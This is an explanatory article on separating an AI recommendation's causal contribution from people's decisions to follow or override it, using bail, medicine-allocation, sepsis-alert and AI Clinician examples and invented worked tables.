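# Separating an AI recommendation's contribution from people's decisions to follow or override it

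## What happens between a recommendation and an outcome

Many courts, hospitals, employers and lenders now give decision-makers recommendations computed by software but leave the final choice to them. For example, a judge may receive a recommendation, based on a risk score, to release or detain a defendant before trial, and a doctor may receive one to order a test. Because the judge or doctor can follow, alter or ignore the advice, a good result can come from the advice itself, from the person's judgment about when to take it, or from a choice the person would have made without it. Researchers separate these causes using tools from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

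At a bail hearing, a judge sees a risk score that advises release and releases the defendant, who returns to court on the scheduled day. If she would have released him anyway, the score contributed nothing to the outcome, however accurate it was. If she had meant to detain him and the score changed her mind, it spared him some weeks in jail, but it didn't improve his attendance, because jailers would have brought him to court. In both cases, the court's file shows advice to release, a release and no missed hearing.

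### From recommendation to outcome

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give each step between the advice and the result a letter:

- A, the recommendation: the action that the tool advises for a case, whether or not anyone sees it.
- Z, the display: whether the person deciding sees the recommendation (Z = 1) or does not (Z = 0).
- D, the decision: the action the person takes.
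- Y, the outcome: what happens to the case afterwards, such as a missed hearing or a new arrest.

The recommendation A exists even when the person deciding doesn't see it (Z = 0). Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe silent deployment, in which the system computes and records its recommendation without showing it to the person deciding. The decision D can therefore match a recommendation that the person never saw. Agreement is any match between D and A. Adherence is agreement with a recommendation that the person saw, and an override is a departure from one. A judge who detains a defendant without seeing the recommendation to release has disagreed with that recommendation but has not overridden it.

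The other piece of notation is for a defendant's potential outcomes. Y(release) is what he would do if the judge released him, and Y(detain) is what he would do if she detained him. Her ruling brings about only one of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe how earlier work by Kosuke Imai and others sorted defendants by their potential outcomes. "Safe" defendants would stay out of trouble whatever the judge decided, "risky" ones would get into trouble whatever she decided, and "preventable" cases would get into trouble only if released.

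The decision also has two versions. D(1) is what the judge would decide if she saw the score, and D(0) is what she would decide without it. The observed outcome is Y(D(Z)), and the contribution of showing the score in one case is the difference between Y(D(1)) and Y(D(0)). That difference is zero whenever D(1) and D(0) are the same.

Y has to include whatever people care about. If it records only missed hearings and new arrests, detaining everybody looks like the best policy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions one remedy, which is to count the harm of bail and detention themselves as well as the harm from what the defendant does. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead measure how well a decision matches what the defendant would do if released without cash bail, and let the analyst choose how heavily to weigh unnecessary cash bail against a release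 that ends in a new crime.

The notation also assumes that showing the judge a score affects the defendant's outcome only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this fails if the judge tells the defendant about the score and he behaves differently as a result. According to McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, it also fails when the advice changes how someone carries out a decision, or changes something that a yes-or-no D leaves out, such as effort or timing. In a bail case, for example, a worrying score might prompt a judge to add conditions such as monitoring or drug testing to a release she would have granted anyway, which could change Y without changing D.

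### Four ways to respond to advice

For a yes-or-no decision, each case belongs to one of four response types, depending on what the person would decide with and without seeing the recommendation.

| Response type | Advice hidden | Advice shown | When the score advises release, the judge ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already agreeing | D matches A | D matches A | releases either way |
| Persuaded | D departs from A | D matches A | would have detained, but releases on seeing the score |
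| Unmoved | D departs from A | D departs from A | detains either way |
| Reversed | D matches A | D departs from A | would have released, but detains on seeing the score |

Wang and Baiocchi define the same four kinds of case under the names always aligned, yielding, never aligned and contrarian. In the "advice shown" column, adherence is the combined share of already agreeing and persuaded cases. Showing the advice changes the decision only in the persuaded and reversed cases. An adherence rate therefore includes decisions that the advice didn't change, and it leaves out the reversed cases, where the advice changed the decision in the direction the tool's designer didn't want. A judge who ignores the score can have high adherence if its advice mostly matches what she would do anyway.

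Reversal happens when a recommendation pushes someone toward the opposite decision. McLaughlin and Spiess assume it away because it would usually take a badly designed algorithm or a decision-maker with contrary motives to explain it. Wang and Baiocchi make the same assumption when they want to isolate the effect of advice among the persuaded cases. The assumption is convenient and probably close to true for many tools, but it could fail. A judge who thinks that a score misses the danger in domestic violence cases might look harder at the defendants it rates as safe, and detain some whom she would otherwise have released.

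A case's type can also change. A manager may respond differently to the same "hire" recommendation depending on whether the tool recommends hiring everyone or only a few applicants, which is why McLaughlin and Spiess make each response depend on the whole rule that produces the recommendations. Wang and Baiocchi let the type depend on how much experience the person has had with the tool. An alert might change a doctor's decision in her first week with a system but not a year later.

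### Four questions about the same tool

People who ask whether a tool "works" may have any of these in mind:

- Is the recommendation accurate? This compares the advice with the facts of the case and involves no judge or doctor. Developers generally answer it on stored test data, and Wang and Baiocchi point out that such tests leave open what would happen once a person received the advice.
- Does showing it improve outcomes? This compares outcomes with the advice on view and with it hidden, across all cases, including those in which the person ignores it. The answer is the display effect.
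- Would following it always improve outcomes? Here the comparison is between taking the recommended action every time and letting people decide. McLaughlin and Spiess call the rule that does best when software decides directly the automation benchmark.
- Do people's overrides improve on it? This takes only the cases in which someone saw the advice and departed from it, and asks whether the person's choice led to a better outcome than the recommended one would have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, pose it for bail judges, whose overrides may add information that the algorithm lacks or may bring back the human errors that it was supposed to reduce.

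An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Judge Hall and Judge Ortiz each hear 100 cases, and the right decision in each case is known. Each judge has 60 already agreeing cases, 10 persuaded, 25 unmoved and 5 reversed, so adherence is 70% for both, and displaying the score changes 15 of each judge's decisions. For both judges, the score is right in 50 of the already agreeing cases and 2 of the reversed ones. The judges differ only in how often the score is right in the persuaded and unmoved cases. It is right in 8 of Hall's 10 persuaded cases and 8 of his 25 unmoved ones, compared with 2 and 14 for Ortiz.

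| Right decisions | Judge Hall | Judge Ortiz |
|---|---|---|
| Following the score in all 100 cases | 68 | 68 |
| Judge with the score hidden, 100 cases | 71 | 71 |
| Judge with the score shown, 100 cases | 78 | 66 |
| Judge's choice in the 30 overrides | 20 | 14 |
| Score's advice in the same 30 cases | 10 | 16 |

The score is less accurate than either judge working alone, and each judge would make three fewer right decisions by always following it. But Hall makes seven more right decisions when she sees the score, because she mostly changes her decision to match it when it is right and keeps her own when it is wrong. Ortiz does the opposite and makes five fewer. Neither the score's accuracy nor the adherence rate reveals these effects.

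Ortiz was right in 52 of the 70 cases where she followed the score's advice, or 74%, which is better than both the score's overall record and her own without it. An auditor who looked only at those 70 cases would also be reassured, even though Ortiz would have decided 50 of the 52 the same way without the score.

### Why court records cannot fill in the table

No real observer has that table, partly because a judge decides each case only once, either with the score or without it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that an analyst can rerun a program on old cases to see what it would have advised, but cannot rerun a loan officer's past decisions without the advice. If a judge sees advice to release a defendant and does so, the file doesn't show whether the score persuaded her or she already agreed. If she detains the defendant instead,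 the file doesn't show whether she would have done so anyway or the score led her to detain someone she would otherwise have released.

Some outcomes are also missing from the record. A court learns whether a defendant will skip his hearing or commit a new crime only if he is free to do so, so Y(release) is never recorded for a defendant who stays in jail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this as a difficulty that arises wherever people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. (In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict.) *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes the same gap in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are recorded only for the cases that the agency chose to investigate.

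Because of selective labels, only some disagreements between a model and a person can be checked against outcomes. D'Amour encountered this as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had granted a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have granted, there was no repayment record to check. The same holds for overrides in a bail court. If a judge releases a defendant against advice to detain, others can later check her decision against what the defendant did. They can't do this when she detains someone she was advised to release, however thoroughly the court records what happens after other defendants are released.

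Analysts cannot safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because judges may have relied on private information when deciding whom to release. Angelova and colleagues distinguish this private information, which only the judge has, from observable information, which is also available to the algorithm. The Public Safety Assessment, the score that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied in a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, draws on age and criminal history. Suppose that two defendants have the same age, history and score, but the sister of one promises at the hearing to drive him to court. The judge releases him and detains the other. The released man turns up for trial. An analyst who has only the recorded data doesn't know about the promise and concludes that the other man would probably have turned up too.

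That conclusion suffers from confounding, which means the groups being compared already differed in a way that affects outcomes. The promised lift made both release and a return to court more likely, so released and jailed defendants differ even when their files match. Adjusting for age or prior arrests cannot remove a difference that nobody recorded. Comparisons between followed and overridden advice have the same problem, since whatever led the judge to override may itself have affected the outcome.

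A judge's private information doesn't necessarily make her overrides good, because she may give weight to something she learns at the hearing that has no bearing on risk. If a court randomly chose which hearings include the score, the defendants in the two groups would be alike on average, including in how many have a helpful sister. This would remove confounding from the comparison between showing the advice and hiding it, but Y(release) would still be missing for everyone in jail.

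These gaps also affect AI systems that developers train on outcomes in use. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) explains that a model trained on such records estimates how cases with characteristics X turn out among those that people selected. In the bail example, the model estimates P(Y | X, D = release), but the developer wanted P(Y | X), the figure for all cases. Developers make a related error when they judge a system by the good outcomes that follow accepted advice, because they credit the system with choices that its users would have made anyway and with the users' skill in rejecting its bad suggestions.

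## The effect of showing advice and the effect of following it

Suppose a hospital shows doctors a tool's recommendation for some patients, picked at random, and hides it for the rest. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups estimates the display effect:

display effect = E[Y(Z=1)] − E[Y(Z=0)]

E is the average over all cases, with the recommendation shown (Z=1) or hidden (Z=0). A hospital deciding whether to turn on the tool needs this number because it measures the combined effect of the tool and how doctors use it.

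It doesn't tell the hospital whether the recommended action is better for patients than the alternative. That is the effect of following, and a display trial can supply it only for the persuaded cases, in which the doctor takes the recommended action because she saw the recommendation. Under some assumptions,

effect of following among persuaded cases = display effect ÷ change in agreement

The change in agreement is the share of decisions that match the recommendation when doctors see it, minus the share that match when they don't. Dividing the effect of showing the advice on outcomes by this change gives what economists call an instrumental-variable ratio. An instrument changes a decision and affects the outcome only through that decision. Here, the instrument is the random choice to show or hide the advice. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment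 Effects*, proved that the ratio gives an average effect for the people whose choice the instrument changes. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, examined the assumptions in more detail and showed what happens when they fail.

### A thousand patients

In this invented example, a tool recommends treatment for all of 1,000 patients. No case is reversed.

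| Response type | Patients | Good outcomes with treatment | Good outcomes without treatment | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already agreeing | 600 | 90% | unknown | treats either way |
| Persuaded | 100 | 70% | 60% | treats only on seeing the advice |
| Unmoved | 300 | 50% | 60% | never treats |

Multiplying out gives the number of good outcomes under three policies.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown | Doctors must follow the advice |
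|---|---|---|---|
| Already agreeing | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Persuaded | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Unmoved | 180 | 180 | 150 |
| All 1,000 patients | 780 | 790 | 760 |

Showing the advice produces 10 more good outcomes per 1,000 patients, so the display effect is 1 percentage point. It also raises agreement by 10 percentage points, from 600 decisions per 1,000 to 700. Dividing 0.01 by 0.10 gives 0.10. This matches the effect of treatment on the persuaded patients, whose chance of a good outcome rises from 60% to 70%.

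An analyst who had only the hospital's records of followed and overridden advice would see a much larger apparent benefit. Doctors followed the advice for 700 patients, of whom 610 (87.1%) did well, and overrode it for 300, of whom 180 (60%) did well. Almost all of this 27-point gap exists because the 600 patients whose doctors already agreed with the advice had good prospects and would have received treatment anyway.

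The hospital would be wrong to forbid overrides on the basis of the same records, because treatment lowers the unmoved patients' chances of a good outcome by 10 points and their doctors were right to withhold it. Requiring doctors to follow the advice gives 760 good outcomes, 2 points worse than having no tool and 3 points worse than showing the advice and letting doctors decide.

An effect this small would be hard to detect in a real trial. With 1,000 patients in each group, the standard error of the display effect (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.8 points, nearly twice the effect. The standard error of the ratio is about 18 points, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies both the effect and its standard error by ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need roughly 26,500 patients in each group.

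### Where the ratio comes from

If showing the advice affects outcomes only through the decision, the already agreeing and unmoved cases add nothing to the effect of showing it. In a persuaded case, the recommended action replaces the alternative, so the outcome changes by the effect of following. In a reversed case, the alternative replaces the recommended action, so the outcome changes by the negative of the effect of following.

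Let p be the share of persuaded cases and r the share of reversed ones, and let F(p) and F(r) be the average effects of following in each. Then

display effect = p × F(p) − r × F(r)

Agreement works similarly. Showing the advice gains a match in each persuaded case and loses one in each reversed case:

change in agreement = p − r

If there are no reversed cases, r is zero and the ratio is p × F(p) ÷ p, which equals F(p). In the example, that is 0.10 × 10 points ÷ 0.10, or 10 points. For the division to work, p must also be above zero, which is the only requirement an analyst can check directly, by seeing whether agreement rose.

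The same trial shows how common each type is. If there are no reversed cases, the 30% of decisions that override visible advice are all unmoved cases, and the 60% that match hidden advice are all already agreeing ones. The remaining 10% are persuaded cases. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* does the same subtraction for an experiment in which 10% of people never take a treatment and 10% always do, whatever the experimenter assigns. The other 80% account for all of the overall effect of 40, so the effect among them is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. In the doctors' trial, the analyst still can't tell which 100 of the 700 patients whose doctors followed the advice are the persuaded cases.

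To measure the change in agreement, the system must also run silently in the hidden group, recording recommendations that doctors don't see. Without that record, an analyst might instead divide by the 70% adherence rate and get 1.4 points. That figure spreads the benefit over all 700 patients whose doctors followed the advice, including 600 for whom the advice made no difference.

### Random display, and other routes to the outcome

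The ratio magnifies any error in the display effect. Suppose the hospital shows the advice on weekdays and hides it at weekends, and weekend patients are sicker, which makes their outcomes 2 points worse regardless of the tool. The apparent display effect is now 3 points and the ratio is 30. Showing the advice at random prevents this error on average, provided the analyst keeps every patient in the assigned group, including patients whose doctors never opened the alert. But if display is randomized patient by patient, a doctor's experience with the tool can still change how she decides cases where the advice is hidden, a problem that Wang and Baiocchi examine.

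The second assumption, the exclusion restriction, is that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. Wang and Baiocchi call this full mediation. Imbens and Angrist point out that random assignment, in this case of whether the advice is shown, doesn't guarantee it and that no test can confirm it, so researchers have to argue for it case by case. It fails if, for example, a warning leads the doctor to examine the patient for longer or to tell the patient that he is at high risk.

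Even a small effect of this sort can badly distort the ratio. Suppose the extra attention raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 point among the 900 patients whose treatment the advice doesn't change. That adds 9 good outcomes, for a total of 799. The display effect becomes 1.9 points, which is correct because showing the advice produces 19 more good outcomes per 1,000. But the ratio becomes 19 points, almost double the true effect of treatment among the persuaded.

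Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that in some common settings the assumption is likely to fail among people whose choice the instrument doesn't change. This could happen with AI advice. A doctor who had already decided to treat might start sooner after seeing that the tool agrees, and a doctor who rejects the advice might order extra tests in case she is wrong. When the advice changes few decisions, these other cases are the great majority, so slight changes in their care add up.

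Researchers can partly check whether showing the advice affects outcomes by some route other than the decision to treat. They can compare consultation times, tests and follow-up visits between the two groups. They can also look at patients whom practically every doctor would treat with or without the tool. If showing the advice changes these patients' outcomes, it must be working by another route. Finding no difference would be reassuring about these patients, but the advice could still affect others by such a route.

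### What reversed cases do to the ratio

The third assumption is that no case is reversed. Imbens and Angrist call this monotonicity, because it requires the instrument to push decisions in only one direction. Their example of a likely failure is a social programme in which two officials screen applicants. Even if one official admits more people overall, she probably turns down some whom her colleague would have accepted. A trial that randomly gave doctors one of two rival tools would have the same problem. The assumption is easier to defend when the comparison is between advice and no advice.

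In the table below, some of the 600 already agreeing patients become reversed cases, whose doctors would treat them without the advice but decide not to after seeing it. Everything else stays the same, so treatment still helps the 100 persuaded patients by 10 points.

| Reversed cases | Effect of treatment on them | Display effect | Change in agreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 point | 10 points | 10 points |
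| 50 | +20 points | 0 | 5 points | 0 |
| 50 | +30 points | −0.5 points | 5 points | −10 points |
| 80 | none | 1 point | 2 points | 50 points |

In the second row, the ratio is zero even though treatment helps every group whose treatment the advice changed, because the 10 good outcomes gained among the persuaded patients cancel the 10 lost among the reversed ones. In the third row, the ratio has the wrong sign. In the last row, it is five times too large because the reversed cases shrink the change in agreement without altering the display effect. The display effect is correct in every row.

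When there are reversed cases, the ratio is only a weighted difference between the effects for persuaded and reversed cases, which de Chaisemartin (2017) warns can be very misleading. An earlier version of the same work, *Defying the LATE?*, shows that the ratio keeps a causal meaning if some of the persuaded cases match the reversed ones in number and in potential outcomes. The effects for these two matched groups then cancel out, and the ratio gives the effect for the remaining persuaded cases.

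In the second row, this would mean that 50 of the 100 persuaded patients gain 20 points from treatment, just as the reversed patients do. The other 50 must then gain nothing on average, so the ratio of zero is right for them. This can't hold in the last row, because 80 persuaded patients with the reversed patients' 90% success rate would have 72 good outcomes with treatment, but all 100 persuaded patients have only 70.

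*Defying the LATE?* describes the condition as very weak in many applications. It may be harder to meet for AI advice, because doctors who react against a tool may well see different patients from those who defer to it. A trial can sometimes reveal reversal, for example if agreement falls among senior doctors when they see the advice. Reversal can still occur when agreement rises in every group, since persuaded cases may outnumber reversed ones.

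### Cases in which the advice changes nothing

Even if all three assumptions hold, the 10-point effect applies to only 100 of the 1,000 patients. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the method provides no information about people whose treatment would be the same whatever the value of the instrument. The already agreeing patients receive treatment in both groups of the trial and the unmoved patients receive it in neither, so the trial can't show how the already agreeing patients would have done without treatment or how the unmoved patients would have done with it.

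The hospital therefore couldn't calculate from its trial that forced following would produce 760 good outcomes. That figure depends on the unmoved patients' 50% success rate with treatment, which is known only because the example is invented. The trial would show that the other 700 patients have 610 good outcomes with treatment. The 300 unmoved patients could add 0 to 300 more, so the total under forced following could be anywhere from 610 to 910.

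Doctors didn't choose their overrides at random. They overrode the advice for the patients whom treatment would hurt, so the 10-point benefit of treatment doesn't extend to the unmoved patients. Assuming that it does would put their success rate under treatment at 70% and the total under forced following at 820 good outcomes, which is 60 too many.

Who counts as persuaded also depends on how the hospital presents the advice. Suppose the hospital requires doctors to write a reason for every override, and to avoid this they treat 100 of the 300 unmoved patients. As a result, 10 fewer of these patients have good outcomes, which cancels the gain among the original 100. Agreement now rises by 20 points, but the display effect and the ratio are both zero. The tool's recommendations haven't changed, but the ratio now averages over a larger group that includes patients harmed by treatment.

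### Medicine deliveries in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's government gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, and a national agency sends them to clinics and hospitals every quarter. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, built a system that predicts demand at each facility and proposes how much to send. In the second quarter of 2023, the agency used it in 5 districts that the government had selected at random from the country's 16. The other 11 kept the existing spreadsheet-based procedure. The display effect here is therefore the effect of offering the new system instead of an older tool, not of offering advice where there was none.

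Planners could override the proposed quantities but rarely did. The researchers measured compliance on a continuous scale by comparing each district's actual allocations with the proposed ones. Compliance ranged from 0.89 in Pujehun to 1 in Tonkolili. The outcome was patient consumption, the amount of medicine facilities handed out, measured in standard deviations across facilities.

| Estimate | Effect on consumption (standard deviations) | Percentage reported |
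|---|---|---|
| Effect of assigning a district to the system, main method | 0.116 | 19% |
| The same, by a simpler method | 0.128 | 21% |
| Effect adjusted for compliance | 0.115 | 37% |

With so few districts, a random draw could easily produce two groups that differ. To account for this, the main method compares the treated facilities with a weighted mix of control facilities that had followed similar trends beforehand. The simpler method compares the change in consumption in the treated districts with the change in the other districts.

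For the adjusted estimate, Chung and colleagues used random assignment as an instrument for compliance. The first-stage coefficient, which corresponds to the change in agreement, was 0.89. They assumed that the relation between assignment and compliance is monotonic and linear, and interpreted the result as the effect of a one-unit increase in compliance.

The jump from 19% to 37% comes from a change in how the researchers computed percentages. Imperfect compliance accounts for little of it, since the two effects are nearly the same in standard deviations and dividing 19% by 0.89 gives only about 21%. For the 19%, the researchers compared average consumption with an estimate of what it would have been without the system, while for the 37% they converted the effect into a percentage for each product and then averaged across products. They also describe the 37% as a rise in consumption in one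 place and a fall in unmet demand in another, though the same number of extra units would generally be a different percentage of each.

Chung and colleagues describe measuring compliance only in the treated districts, so the 0.89 measures how closely planners there kept to the proposed quantities, not how far the system moved them from what they would have sent anyway. Planners with a spreadsheet would have matched part of the plan without seeing it, because they too relied on recent consumption. If they would have scored 0.5 on the same scale, the system raised agreement by about 0.39, and the effect per unit of change would be more than twice the published one.

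The researchers defend the exclusion restriction by arguing that patients and facility staff didn't know about the new system, and that assignment couldn't alter deliveries unless a district adopted the proposed quantities. This argument is more convincing here than it would be for an alert on a doctor's screen, because the planners who saw the advice never met the patients. It still has gaps, because the project also trained policymakers and frontline workers, and the system listed which stock to collect from which warehouse. Either could have made deliveries smoother without changing the quantities.

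Chung and colleagues conclude that complying with the system was generally beneficial. That is a reasonable reading of the average effect, but the average does not show whether the planners in Pujehun, who departed furthest from the proposed quantities, served their patients better or worse than the system would have.

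## Comparing followed advice with overridden advice in clinical records

A hospital that shows a tool's advice to every doctor can't estimate a display effect, but it usually has a log of which advice the doctors followed. Researchers often use such logs to compare patients whose doctor followed the advice with patients whose doctor didn't. In the thousand-patient example, this comparison produced a 27-point gap, almost none of which came from the advice. Drug researchers encountered the same problem with placebos decades ago.

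### Patients who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned them to one of several drugs or to a placebo. Five years later, 20.0% of the men assigned to clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, had died, as had 20.9% of those assigned to the placebo. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of each group took less than 80% of their pills, so the investigators wondered whether clofibrate had helped the men who took it properly.

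In 1980 the Coronary Drug Project researchers reported that men who took their placebo faithfully died less often than men who didn't. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, give the gap as 10.9 percentage points, about twelve times the difference between clofibrate and placebo. A placebo can't explain that gap, so the men themselves must have differed. People who follow medical instructions tend to be healthier, or to live more carefully, than people who don't, which is known as the healthy-adherer problem. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites several other studies with the same pattern, including one in which people who took their placebo regularly had fewer road and workplace accidents.

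The 1980 investigators adjusted for many risk factors, but the gap remained. Murray and Hernán used better methods and more of the data. They adjusted for 39 baseline characteristics and for the men's health and habits at each four-monthly visit, because a man who falls ill may stop taking his pills. Their earlier reanalysis had cut the gap to 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0), and their 2018 estimates ranged from −0.7 to 4.5. The newer estimates are imprecise. The main one is almost exactly zero, but its interval runs from −12 to 13, which includes the original gap.

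Adjustment can therefore work when the records are detailed enough. But Murray and Hernán could tell that it had worked only because they knew a placebo's true effect is roughly zero, and nobody knows the true effect of a sepsis alert.

### Sepsis alerts confirmed within three hours

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and delays in treating it can be fatal. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, scans patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases. A clinician then evaluates the patient and records whether she suspects sepsis.

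In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper, Roy Adams and others reported on the system's use at five hospitals. They compared 4,220 septic patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours with 2,657 whose clinician didn't. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative difference of 18.7%. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that quotes these figures, adds that confounding may remain because the clinicians' responses were not randomized.

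Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it can't measure the effect of displaying one. It also leaves out false alarms. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those. The mortality figure doesn't include any burden of evaluating the alerts that weren't confirmed.

Even among septic patients, the two groups could differ for reasons unrelated to the alert. Typical cases are easier to confirm. A patient with a fever, low blood pressure and a known infection may be confirmed quickly, while one whose symptoms could equally come from heart failure may be confirmed later and do worse regardless of the delay. Severity can also bias the comparison against the tool. In a critique of the study, *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues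 (2022) note that 75% of the promptly confirmed patients had high lactate, a warning sign in a blood test, compared with 61% of the others. Adams and his co-authors adjusted for laboratory results, vital signs, severity and other illnesses, but couldn't adjust for what doctors noticed at the bedside and didn't record.

Crowded wards could also explain why slow confirmation accompanies worse outcomes, even if the alerts were useless, because busy staff may take longer both to open alerts and to treat patients. *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'* (Adams, Henry and Saria, 2022), a reply to the critique, reports that admissions were slightly higher, relative to each unit's monthly average, when clinicians confirmed alerts promptly. The crowding explanation predicts the opposite.

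Clinicians also differ, and one who answers alerts quickly may be quicker to give antibiotics and to notice that a patient is getting worse. None of the variables named in the reply describes the clinician. Comparing patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed promptly with the same clinician's other patients would remove the effect of lasting differences in skill between clinicians, but not of day-to-day changes in a clinician's performance.

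The three-hour window also biases the comparison, because clinicians can't confirm an alert for a patient who has already died. Suppose a useless alert goes off for 1,000 patients, and 20 of them die before anyone can respond. Clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 600 of the remaining 980, and 10% of those 600 and 10% of the other 380 die later. Mortality is then 10% in the confirmed group but 14.5% (58 of 400) in the unconfirmed group, because the unconfirmed group includes all 20 early deaths.

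Analysts can avoid this by counting deaths only from the three-hour mark, among patients still alive then. Nemati and colleagues describe the TREWS sample as patients who received their first antibiotic after the alert and within 24 hours of it. This rule reduces the problem by excluding anyone who died untreated, but it also selects patients based on a treatment that the clinician's response may have influenced.

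### An alert triggered by coin flips

The critics worried most about clinicians who already suspected sepsis when the alert arrived. These clinicians would confirm the alert at once and treat the patient promptly, but would have given the same treatment without it. The design of TREWS made this more likely because, at the clinicians' request, its developers had it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting.

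Nemati and colleagues tested the idea with imaginary alerts that served as placebos. Using emergency records from two hospital systems, they gave each septic patient an alert at a random time. They assigned 60% of the patients who by that time had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L to the "study arm", which represented prompt confirmation, and everyone else to the control arm. No clinician saw these alerts, yet mortality was 3.3% in the study arm and 6.4% in the control arm in one system, and 3.6% and 5.1% in the other. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level and severity. It disappeared only when they adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all.

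Adams and colleagues replied that the critics had simply assumed the behaviour that produced this result. In the simulation, every patient in the study arm already had a lactate result. The real groups differed much less in what clinicians had ordered during the 24 hours before the alert:

| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
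| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

Adjusting also for these orders, how busy the unit was, and the time of day reduced the mortality difference from 3.3 to 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

The reply is right that the coin-flip simulation exaggerates. It shows that this study design can produce a large apparent benefit where none exists, but not how much of the TREWS result arose that way. But the difference shrank by about a sixth when the analysts adjusted for a few crude signs of suspicion, and better measures might shrink it further. A blood culture order shows that a clinician had thought of infection, but not how worried she was. Adams and colleagues accept that nobody can measure her suspicion directly.

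Both sides have commercial ties. Two of the critics co-founded a startup called Healcisio, and Saria lists a company, Bayesian Health, among her affiliations.

The original TREWS paper called for large randomized trials to confirm its findings, but some later articles omit that caution. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* states that mortality fell when clinicians acted on the alerts within three hours. Randomized evidence on such systems is scarce. Of the 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in the systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured the alerts' effects in practice and only one was a randomized trial.

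### Doses that matched an algorithm nobody had seen

The AI Clinician, developed largely at Imperial College London, recommends how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give patients with sepsis in intensive care every four hours. Its developers trained it on past patients' records by reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions with the best eventual result, in this case survival.

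They published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, along with a test on about 79,000 admissions to other hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones, and rose as the doses moved further away in either direction. Imperial BRC (2018), the university's biomedical research centre, announced that patients were less likely to survive when the doctor's decision differed from the system's.

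None of those doctors had seen the system's advice, so the records show only whether their decisions matched it, and the advice can't have caused any of the survival difference. Readers easily miss this. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, for example, states that mortality was lower when prescribers "followed" the suggestions, which implies that they had seen them.

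The comparison could still be useful if it showed that the recommended doses were better, but Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) give a strong reason to doubt that it does in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained their own dosing policy on sepsis records and plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses. The graph was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They then drew the same graph for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Both gave a similar U, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

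The never-treat policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap between the recommended and actual doses is the dose the patient received. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so mortality rises with the gap. Results for the other two policies were similar because of how the researchers had grouped the doses. A few patients had received huge doses, and compared with these, all but the highest recommended doses were close to zero.

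Gottesman and colleagues posted this work in May 2018, months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, and advised researchers to avoid such graphs. Three of them also helped develop the AI Clinician. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still used the same kind of comparison.

The AI Clinician's developers also made a more formal argument using importance sampling, which estimates how a new policy would perform by giving more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have recommended. If the policy names a single action at each step, the only patients who count are the few whose doctors matched it at every step. A doctor who matched half the time, independently at each step, would match 13 steps in a row for one patient in 8,192. In the test by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 out of 3,855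 patients counted, and their stays were much shorter than usual. With one version of the method, the never-treat policy scored best because the only patients who counted were healthy enough to need neither fluids nor vasopressors.

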